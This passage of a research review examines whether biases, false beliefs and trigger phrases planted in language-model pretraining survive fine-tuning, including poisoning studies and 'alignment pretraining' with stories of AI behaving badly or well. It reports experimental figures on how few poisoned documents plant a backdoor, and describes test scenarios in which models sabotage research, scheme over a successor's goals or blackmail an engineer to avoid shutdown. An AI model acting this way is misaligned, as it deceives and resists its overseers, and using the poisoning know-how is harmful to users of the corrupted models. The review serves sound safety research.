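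Freezing the earlier layers protected a bias reduction in only one of three tests, even though it protects a planted square. With Stormfront as the intermediate data, freezing lowered the bias score on Gab from 12.2 to 7.8. With the datasets swapped, the score rose from 6.9 to 8.2, and accuracy on the African American English tweets fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple, misleading cues.

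### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies used the same base model, and neither changed its pretraining text. They differ in most other respects:

| | Steed and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change before the final stage | Edited or noisy word vectors, or no pretraining | Extra training of the whole network |
| Final tasks | Occupations, toxicity | Mainly hate speech, toxicity and coreference |
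| Main evidence | Error rates on the task's own test data | Errors on separate sets built to expose bias |

The kind of change probably matters most to whether it survives fine-tuning. SentDebias alters the network's input but does not teach the network to judge a comment without relying on the group it mentions. Jin and colleagues taught their models to do that, often on a task almost identical to the final one. In the face experiments, inherited bias also lasted longer when both stages had the same task.

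The results also look more alike when they are compared on the same measure. On the final task's test data, the penalty changed Jin and colleagues' bias score from 37.4 to 34.3, from 47.5 to 42.7 and from 17.8 to 18.0 in the three hate-speech experiments. Jin and colleagues consider these figures less reliable because few test examples mention each group, but the figures are consistent with the small effects that Steed and colleagues found. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction and read Jin and colleagues' result as evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model learned in pretraining, because the bias reduction was itself a form of fine-tuning.

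### Changing the text instead of the weights

Other experiments changed the pretraining text. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes pretraining BERT on Wikipedia sentences together with copies in which gendered words were swapped. Models picked up gendered correlations while learning a sentence-similarity task, but models whose bias had been reduced beforehand did so less than their baselines. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares using swapped text from the start with adding it in 50,000 extra steps at the end. It repeats the late addition over several pretraining seeds and trains five coreference models per pretraining run, so the results reflect random variation in both stages.

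In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) instead added a political slant to RoBERTa. They continued its pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news outlets or Reddit, after filtering out likely hate speech. To check that this had changed the models' slant, they tested the models' agreement with 62 political statements. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Most other shifts were much smaller.

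They then fine-tuned each version on the same data. The table shows the percentage balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally. The two hate-speech columns use different official subsets of the same collection.

| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech, identity set | Hate speech, demographic set | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
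| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |

The four slanted models differ by less than a point on hate speech and by 2.6 points on misinformation. The misinformation task had about 21,000 training examples, compared with 77,000 and 133,000 for hate speech, so the slant may have lasted better with less fine-tuning. The slant may also be more relevant to judging political claims than to detecting hate speech.

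Differences between the models were modest for individual target groups, as they were for overall accuracy. Averaged over news and Reddit, the left-leaning models scored 1.5 points higher than the right-leaning ones on hate speech against Black people and 0.9 points lower on hate speech against white people. They also averaged 0.6 points higher on hate speech against men, although Feng and colleagues write that right-leaning models tend to do better there.

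For misinformation, each side's models were generally better at judging claims from the other side's media. This held for eight of ten outlets, all but NPR and Breitbart. The widest gap was for CNN, where right-leaning models averaged 90.0% and left-leaning ones 86.2%. Some outlets contribute very few test items. The scores for *National Review*, 96.3% and 92.6%, match 26 and 25 correct answers out of 27, so they may differ by a single item.

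This is close to a planting experiment, because only the extra text differs between the models. But Feng and colleagues trained just one RoBERTa on each text, so the variation they report cannot include chance differences from the extra pretraining. They also collected politically neutral text but did not use models trained on it in the final tasks. Such models would have been a better baseline than RoBERTa without extra training.

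### When both measures test the same association

Transfer is easier to see when the fine-tuned model can express the association directly. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, gave text summarisation models short biographies in which they had changed only the person's name, to one typical of another country. Given the biography of a French sprinter renamed Naoki Tsukahara, one model wrote that he was born in Tokyo.

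The intrinsic test measured how well the pretrained model completed "[name] is a citizen of ___". Across countries, its success had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how often the fine-tuned summariser invented the corresponding nationality. Fine-tuning on two cleaner news datasets made such errors rarer, but the correlation remained high, at above 0.9. Nobody altered the pretrained association, so this is weaker evidence of causation than an intervention would give.

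BART, the main model in the study, invented nationalities in 12.9% of summaries after full fine-tuning, 6.7% when only small added modules were trained, and 4.6% when only the last layer was trained. This was unexpected because freezing layers in the image experiments usually preserved more of the planted feature. However, the last-layer model copied longer passages from the article, which leaves less room for invention, and all three versions made most of their errors on Asian names.

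Developers now often adapt large models with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. Prompting changes no weights, so bias learned in pretraining is expected to remain. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports that gender bias in coreference before prompting was highly correlated with the bias afterward. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, the correlations were at least 0.94 for gender in coreference and at least 0.69 for religion in question answering. No prompt-based remedy worked consistently.

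### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues avoided pretraining by swapping instruction data between OLMo and T5. The table illustrates their method with one of their 32 measures, belief bias, which is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The scores are averages for logically valid arguments, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Source model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
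|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The source model determines the direction, and the choice of instruction data hardly matters. But the two models scored almost the same before fine-tuning. Whatever separates them showed up only after fine-tuning, so a test of the source model alone would have missed it. Itzhak and colleagues chose this measure partly because the two models were already known to differ on it, so it is a clear example but not a typical one.

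Over all 32 biases, the pattern is weaker. The average distance between two models' bias scores was 1.18 if they shared a source model and 1.33 if they did not. It was 1.24 if they shared instruction data and 1.28 if they did not. Random seeds also affected some biases more than the study's word "mild" suggests. Three runs of OLMo on the same data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

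The fine-tuning was lighter than usual, which may have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. The researchers used LoRA and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. T5 then scored 0.10 for belief bias, while the publicly released version, fully fine-tuned on Flan, scores 0.50. But the researchers found the same grouping by source model in six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, so LoRA cannot fully explain it. Llama 2 and Mistral are also closer to each other in size and design than OLMo and T5 are.

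A swap compares the influence of two whole training stages in models that people use, and the result depends on which alternatives the researchers choose. Flan and Tulu-2 are both general instruction collections, and neither was designed to counteract cognitive biases. If one had been full of examples that penalised belief bias, the instruction data might have looked far more important. Planting changes one known property of the pretraining data, so it can show that this property causes a later behavior, but not how much of an ordinary model's bias has the same origin.

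## False beliefs and trigger phrases planted in language-model pretraining

Feng and colleagues added slanted text to a model that others had pretrained. Since late 2024, a few groups have instead trained language models from scratch on text they control, so they can plant a false claim or a trigger phrase and check whether it persists in the finished assistant. Their main motive is security. The AI company Anthropic points out that developers pretrain large models on public text from the internet, including personal websites and blogs, so anyone can publish something that ends up in the training data. *Layer of Truth* (2025) adds that developers often continue to pretrain existing models on newly collected text, so false claims can also enter after the initial pretraining.

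A language model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. Experimenters plant a behavior by adding documents in which it occurs. Prevalence is the share of all tokens that belong to these documents, and predictiveness is how reliably the planted behavior follows the trigger.

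Post-training uses much less text than pretraining and usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the one people preferred more probable relative to the other. The model still predicts tokens in both stages, so it can keep its last layer.

Experimenters can test a trigger phrase much as they test the yellow square, by adding it to a prompt and leaving the rest unchanged. A planted preference for one brand of printer, or a planted belief about mountains or AI systems, needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject. With no trigger to add or remove, experimenters have to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the planted data.

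### Fifty pairs of products and fifty false facts

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted both false beliefs and trigger phrases. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text. Planted documents, inserted at random positions, made up 0.1% of the total, or 100 million tokens. These models and matching models trained without the planted documents then went through the same two stages of post-training, which used one set of conversations chosen for helpfulness and another chosen for safety.

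For the belief experiment, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparisons. They picked the favored product in each product pair at random. In the factual pairs, they always favored the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They wrote 50 questions about each pair with the help of a language model, planted 40 with answers that favored the chosen product or the false claim, and held out the other 10 for testing.

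The test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to two prepared answers, one favoring the target and one favoring the alternative, rather than asking the model to write its own. Zhang and colleagues calculate the percentage of held-out questions (500 for products and 500 for facts) on which the target's answer is more probable, then subtract the clean twin's percentage from the planted model's.

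After both stages of post-training, the models trained on planted data favored the targets more often than matching clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues plot the increases on axes that end at 25 percentage points, so planting shifted a net of at most about a quarter of the held-out questions toward the targets. They saw no clear relationship between the increase and model size. In one example, Texas is more than one and a half times as large as California, but the largest model trained on planted data answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave an area for each state.

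That increase matters more than its size suggests, because a clean twin should already favor a randomly chosen product about half of the time, which limits the possible increase for products to about 50 points. The planted text was also divided among 100 pairs, so each received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, and the corpus still contained ordinary text in which Everest is taller.

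However, the model saw each planted question many times. The 100 million tokens contained 4,000 different questions, or about 25,000 tokens per question. Even if a question and its answer took 100 tokens, the model would have seen each one about 250 times. The experiment is therefore evidence about claims repeated in nearly the same words, not about a false statement that appears on a few web pages.

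The held-out questions reword the same comparisons, so they don't test whether a model that ranks Mont Blanc above Everest also changes its answers about other mountains. The 500 questions also aren't independent observations, since a model probably tends to answer the ten questions about one pair consistently. If it always did, the standard error of a percentage near 50% would be about 7 points instead of 2. Testing both twins on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but small differences between model sizes still mean little. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have pretrained each planted model only once, since the 105 saved models they planned to release correspond to one run for each of seven plantings at five sizes, saved at three stages.

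Like the attack success rate, this test counts only flipped answers, so it can miss a large shift in the probabilities. The average change in log-odds would show how far planting moved the models' answers, including those that did not flip.

The models were also weaker than fully trained ones. The clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the same architecture trained on the full corpus, about twenty times as much data. A better-trained model might retain correct facts better, or it might learn the planted false ones more easily.

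### How little planted text was enough

A planted trigger had a much larger effect than the planted beliefs. The model was supposed to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and answer normally otherwise. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if a separate language model gave it a perplexity above 100, which roughly means the average token had a probability below 1%.

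When 0.1% of the pretraining text was planted, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, even after both stages of post-training. Without the trigger, these models were indistinguishable on this measure from matching models trained without the planted text. A planted tendency to repeat the prompt when a trigger appeared also survived post-training, most clearly in the larger models.

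The researchers then pretrained models of every size with less planted text, but only for the gibberish behavior:

| Planted share | Planted tokens | Effect of the trigger after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |

The effect therefore levels off at high shares, as it may have done for the yellow square. This series also shows that the effect begins somewhere between one and ten planted tokens per million, at least for this behavior in a corpus of this size.

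### A share or a number of documents?

Every model in this series trained on 100 billion tokens, so the share of planted text and the number of planted documents always rose together, and their effects can't be separated. With ten times as much clean text, a planted behavior would need ten times as many planted documents if it requires a fixed share of the corpus, but no more than before if it requires a fixed number.

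Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two for the gibberish behavior. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

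The experiment compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. An increase above 50 with the trigger meant that the text had visibly degraded. With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but planting 100 documents failed.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table shows how their share of the corpus shrinks as the corpus grows, and how many such documents would make up 0.1% of each corpus.

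| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If the outcome depended on the planted documents' share of the training data, 250 documents should have affected the largest model about as much as 12 would affect the smallest. Even 100 documents were too few for the smallest model, so 250 should have failed in the largest. The researchers would have needed about 5,400 documents in the largest model's data to match the share in the smallest model's.

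Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution by clean text. But the planting worked about equally well in the runs with half and twice as much text, which varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping the model the same size. This helps rule out faster learning in larger models as the whole explanation.

The smallest number of documents that works is "near-constant" only to within a factor of 2.5. Souly and colleagues tested just three numbers of documents, which place the minimum somewhere between 100 and 250. The corpora varied far more in size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

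The two studies agree fairly well if we count planted tokens. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect with 100,000 and a clear one with a million, while Souly and colleagues found that 168,000 were too few and 420,000 were enough. But Zhang and colleagues used shorter planted documents, so their lowest dose may have contained a few hundred of them and still had no clear effect. They also measured the behavior after post-training, when it may already have partly faded. The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to one behavior, one kind of document and one stage of training.

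Souly and colleagues found a similar result for a second behavior. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. When they kept the learning rate the same, planting the examples a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or near the end made little difference. The model needed more examples when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on planted text, and a batch with many planted examples still counts as only one step.

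### Why the answer may differ for beliefs

In the linear example, no amount of clean data changed the trigger weight. This suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the training data when the trigger phrase never occurs in clean text.

The share matters more for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining text with corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They compared each model with a clean twin and found that the relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

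Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *a* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Suppose it is 1.5. Doubling the share then makes the damage about 2.8 times as large. If the amount of corrupted text stays the same while the corpus grows tenfold, the share drops to a tenth and the damage to about a thirtieth, provided that C and *a* don't change.

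Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent *a* would generally be 2 if the training loss were a smooth function of the corrupted share ε and the clean model were already at its optimum. The weights would then shift in proportion to ε, and near an optimum a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. The researchers attribute the fractional exponent to rare but influential examples in the data. In their simplified model, limiting the influence of extreme examples protects against corrupted text but also discards useful information, and the best compromise changes with the corrupted share.

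A planted belief may behave more like general quality than like a trigger, because clean text contradicts it. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 1,000 statements that Everest is taller than Mont Blanc, and experimenters add 2,000 that it is not. In a similar corpus ten times as large, about 10,000 true statements would outnumber the same 2,000 false ones, so the number of false statements needed would grow with the corpus. Preferences between products might be easier to plant, because ordinary text disagrees about them, and false claims about obscure subjects might be easier still.

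This is a prediction, since Zhang and colleagues planted beliefs only at 0.1% of the data, in corpora of one size. The result that 250 documents are enough is therefore weak evidence of how much text it would take to change what a large model recommends or believes. Experimenters could plant the same number of false statements in corpora of increasing size, once about well-known facts and once about invented subjects that clean text never mentions.

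### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues also measured how quickly a planted behavior fades. They trained Pythia until the trigger made it switch to German almost every time, then continued with clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the planted examples through training, but not in a simple way. One model lost the behavior faster than another at first, yet showed it more often after 3,000 steps.

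In another test, they planted the behavior in five batches near the end of pretraining and ran the remaining steps, about 1,000 of them, on clean text. The success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as long. For instance, if it fell by 10 points in the first 10 steps, it might take 100 steps to fall by 20 points and 1,000 to fall by 30. A short clean run can therefore make the behavior seem to be disappearing quickly when most of it will last much longer.

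Enough clean training may still remove a planted behavior. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted one at the start of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter assistant, then trained the model on clean examples. After 100,000 of these, the success rate was close to zero. But this result may not carry over to behaviors learned in pretraining.

Much less data was enough to suppress the behavior when the data contradicted it directly. To imitate safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the planted Pythia model on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers. The model then almost never responded to the trigger in German, whether or not they had first trained it to follow instructions. They had planted the same behavior in GPT-3.5 Turbo during fine-tuning, and 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30%.

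The gibberish trigger in the earlier study survived two full stages of post-training because ordinary conversations are clean data and expose no mistake for training to correct. The corrective examples worked so well here because a model that tends to answer German questions in German makes a mistake on every one of them. Training on them probably weakened the model's general tendency to produce German, which the trigger depended on. Most planted preferences between products would escape correction as the gibberish did, because few post-training conversations compare two brands of printer.

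The same reasoning suggests that safety training should weaken a planted tendency to comply with harmful requests, because it shows the model such requests together with refusals. In experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), this tendency did not measurably survive safety training. They concluded in the first version of the paper that safety training had overwritten it, but withdrew that explanation in the published version because the models had not learned the behavior reliably even before safety training. The result therefore shows that the behavior was hard to plant, but not that safety training can remove it.

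Other evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and others in which planted behaviors survived safety training, particularly in larger models, but the researchers planted them after pretraining. Souly and colleagues caution that they have not tested realistic post-training. They used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights frozen, for at least part of Pythia's fine-tuning. If they also used it for the corrective examples, those weights still contain the planted response.

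Hu, Hu and colleagues extended the method to software agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They found that planted behavior survived clean post-training, including a third stage of reinforcement learning, and that it survived more strongly in larger models.

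## Stories about AI planted in pretraining

The planted false beliefs and trigger phrases affected particular questions or prompts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) planted a broader disposition. They added documents about AI systems behaving badly or well to the pretraining text, then tested whether the finished assistant tended to do the same. The web contains a lot of writing about dangerous AI, from science fiction to safety research, and a model that is later told it is an AI assistant may act like the AI systems it has read about. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misaligned behavior goes against what an AI system's developers intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

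These experiments fit the idea of a spurious feature only loosely. The closest thing to a cue is the word "AI" in the prompt, and the closest thing to a label is what the AI system in the document does. If most AIs in the text scheme against people, the word predicts scheming, although that has no bearing on how an assistant should behave. But nearly every conversation with an assistant treats the model as an AI, so experimenters can't simply add and remove the cue as they can with a yellow square. The documents also describe AI systems from the outside, while the test puts the model in the AI's place.

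Changing which AI the prompt describes is a partial counterfactual test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a scenario that tempts Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. They suggest that safety training had linked good behavior partly to the name Claude, and that under other names the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably from science fiction.

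### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained it on another 50 billion. Midtraining is a late part of pretraining that uses longer and better text. They trained the baseline model on ordinary text. For the bad-example and good-example models, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the same text, written by other language models, about AI systems acting badly or well. For the fourth model, they filtered out most of the text about AI.

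The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles, blogs and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 on an AI safety textbook.

For each article question, there are on average 2,780 documents in which an AI takes the misaligned option and 2,815 in which it takes the aligned one. The documents include news stories, research papers and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. Each set contains about two million tokens per question, roughly twice what Zhang and colleagues used for each planted belief, in a corpus more than five times as large as theirs. The researchers made no documents for the textbook questions, so those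 questions test whether the disposition spreads beyond the planted scenarios.

The filtered model is an imprecise control. The researchers used a keyword list to flag 9.3% of the pretraining text and replaced the flagged text with repeats of the rest. The list included the names of AI companies and ordinary technical terms such as "transformer", so filtering removed much more than stories about dangerous machines.

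### Results before post-training

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to questions without matching documents. The bad examples raised the rate by six points on the matched questions and didn't change it on the others. Filtering helped much less than the good examples, and combining the two lowered the rate on matched questions only a little further, to 4%.

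A model that answers at random would score 50%. So would one that always picks the first option, because the researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders. The baseline had the strongest position bias of any model, which pulls its score towards 50%. Part of its 45% may therefore reflect this bias rather than an expectation that AIs behave badly, in which case filtering helps less than it appears to.

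Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours, so Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind. Their error bars of one or two points reflect variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not chance differences between training runs. Such differences are unlikely to explain a drop of 36 points, but they could explain a rise of six.

### The reversal after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on the matched questions. In the last column, the prompt also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

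| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After, no added prompt | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Bad examples | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Good examples | 9 | 13 | 9 |

The good-example model kept most of its advantage, though its rate rose slightly during post-training when tested without the added prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute such rises to a mismatch in topics. The planted documents concern deception, power-seeking and loss of human control, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concern dangerous requests and toxic language. Post-training was therefore close to clean data with respect to the planted disposition.

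That would explain why the good disposition lasted, but the bad one should then have lasted too. Instead, the bad-example model went from the worst of the four to the second best. The same happened on the questions without matching documents. Its rate there fell from 40% to 15% with the added prompt, compared with 31% for the baseline.

Tice and colleagues suggest that exposing a model to a lot of bad behavior early in training makes that behavior easier to target later. They take the idea from a study of toxic text.

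### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in shares from 0% to 25%. They trained two models at each share.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal signals away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores for one of their two test sets, on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better.

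| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan started out more toxic but ended up less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering also made it worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, but its advantage held with weak steering, where it had a toxicity score of 16.3 at a loss of 2.65. The clean model was worse on both measures even with medium steering, scoring 28.3 at a loss of 2.72. With steering, the benefit was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank at higher shares.

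Li and colleagues explain this through the way networks store features as directions. A network with more features than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless feature, pushing the signal one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless feature's direction. In a tiny model that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and more data about them reduced the overlap. Toxicity is rare in filtered web text, so it may be entangled with unrelated features there. The mixed feature in the linear example posed the same problem.

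The evidence for this in the language models is weaker. Linear classifiers could read toxicity from the internal signals of a model trained with 25% 4chan data better than from those of the clean model, by about one percentage point on average. This shows that toxicity was easier to detect, but not how much it overlapped with other features.

The study gives some support to the explanation for the reversal, since preference training was part of both pipelines and removed much more toxicity from the 4chan model. But Tice and colleagues did not test whether their bad-example model represented misalignment more distinctly than the baseline did. Their safety data also mostly covered other topics, so it isn't obvious what would have targeted the planted behavior.

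A model that looks better after post-training may still be more fragile. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models pretrained on artificial data with varying amounts of a "bad" variant, then fine-tuned on the good one. When later training made a model bad at one task, the bad behavior spread further to other tasks if the model had seen more of the bad variant in pretraining. The spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the change in the trained task.

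### When the documents go in

Tice and colleagues also tried planting the documents later. One pair of models saw them only during midtraining. Another pair had an extra stage of training after midtraining on one billion tokens, half of them from the planted documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on matched questions. The figures measured after post-training are for the helpful, honest and harmless prompt.

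| When the documents were planted | Planted tokens | Bad examples, before post-training | Bad examples, after | Good examples, before | Good examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (baseline) | 0 | 45 | 34 | 45 | 34 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51 | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67 | 42 | 6 | 14 |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 74 | 43 | 1 | 9 |

Planting good examples in the extra stage gave the same final rate as planting them throughout, with less than a tenth of the planted text. Planting them only in midtraining gave about four-fifths of the benefit with this prompt, but only about half without it. Late planting costs developers far less money because they can start from an existing model.

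Both schedules that planted the bad examples late left the model with more misaligned answers than the baseline after post-training, while planting them throughout left it with fewer. The first version of the study, posted in December 2025 and also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, planted bad documents only in midtraining. Without the added prompt, 60% of that model's answers were misaligned, against 46% for its baseline. Whether bad examples increase or reduce misalignment therefore depends on when they are planted.

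It is unclear whether timing or quantity made the difference, because the late schedules used a tenth as many planted tokens. Spreading 0.5 billion tokens over all of pretraining would separate the two. Post-training may also not be the only stage that reduces misaligned answers. For the model that saw bad examples throughout, the rate of misaligned answers dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this.

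In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing with a different kind of text. They pretrained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and trained one only on safe text. For the other three, they added refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the harm to the safe text, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training.

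With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models before post-training, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. With a search method that drops continuations likely to turn harmful, starting immediately worked best. These results agree with Li and colleagues that keeping all bad material out of pretraining is not the safest choice. However, a later start also means less added text, so timing and quantity again changed together.

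### What the questions can and cannot measure

In the main test, the models answer with a single letter. The researchers included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining and repeated them in post-training so that such small models could answer in this format. This training should not favor any of the four models, but the results come from a format they had been trained on. Picking the aligned option in a one-paragraph dilemma is also very different from behaving well over a long task with real tools.

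The planted documents closely resemble the test questions. Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of fiction about kind and reliable AI characters, with about 880 million and 350 million tokens, and both worked much less well than the documents based on the test scenarios. A reader of the first version of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from the documents' resemblance to the questions. The researchers replied that long stories contain far fewer direct descriptions of how an AI should behave. Both explanations could be true. The textbook questions rule out simple memorising of the scenarios, but they have the same format and author as the matched questions and cover similar dangers.

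The planting made less difference on broader tests. The good-example model scored lower than the baseline on two of three "dark" personality traits before post-training, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. Every model was susceptible to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model misbehave much more widely. Even the good-example model gave extreme answers to unrelated questions after training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice.

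The first version and the revised one also had different results after further harmless training. In the first, about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and programming examples returned the baseline and bad-example models to roughly the rates of misaligned answers they had before post-training. In the revised study, 728 million tokens of similar material left all the models near their post-trained rates. Results also differed for filtered models that saw good examples only in midtraining, although the set-up was nearly identical. After post-training, with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, 24% of their answers were misaligned in the first version and 13% in the revised one. This gap is a reason for some caution about ten-point differences between models.

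### Tests in larger models

The closest replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the good documents and another on the same amount of the bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, without any safety training.

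On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on the good and bad documents usually scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model that had seen neither. The model trained on the good documents blackmailed less in one test, but the one trained on the bad documents did better on a set of difficult moral and practical trade-offs. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly.

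This is further evidence that bad examples can be harmless or even helpful, but they can't have helped by giving safety training a clearer target, because there was no safety training. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make the possibility of misbehavior more salient to the model. A fourth copy trained on neutral documents of the same length would have shown whether the effect depends on the documents' subject or whether any extra training would produce it.

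Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and is moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This training was designed to make the model less harmful, so it encouraged similar behavior to the documents, unlike the mathematics and programming training in the OpenAI experiment.

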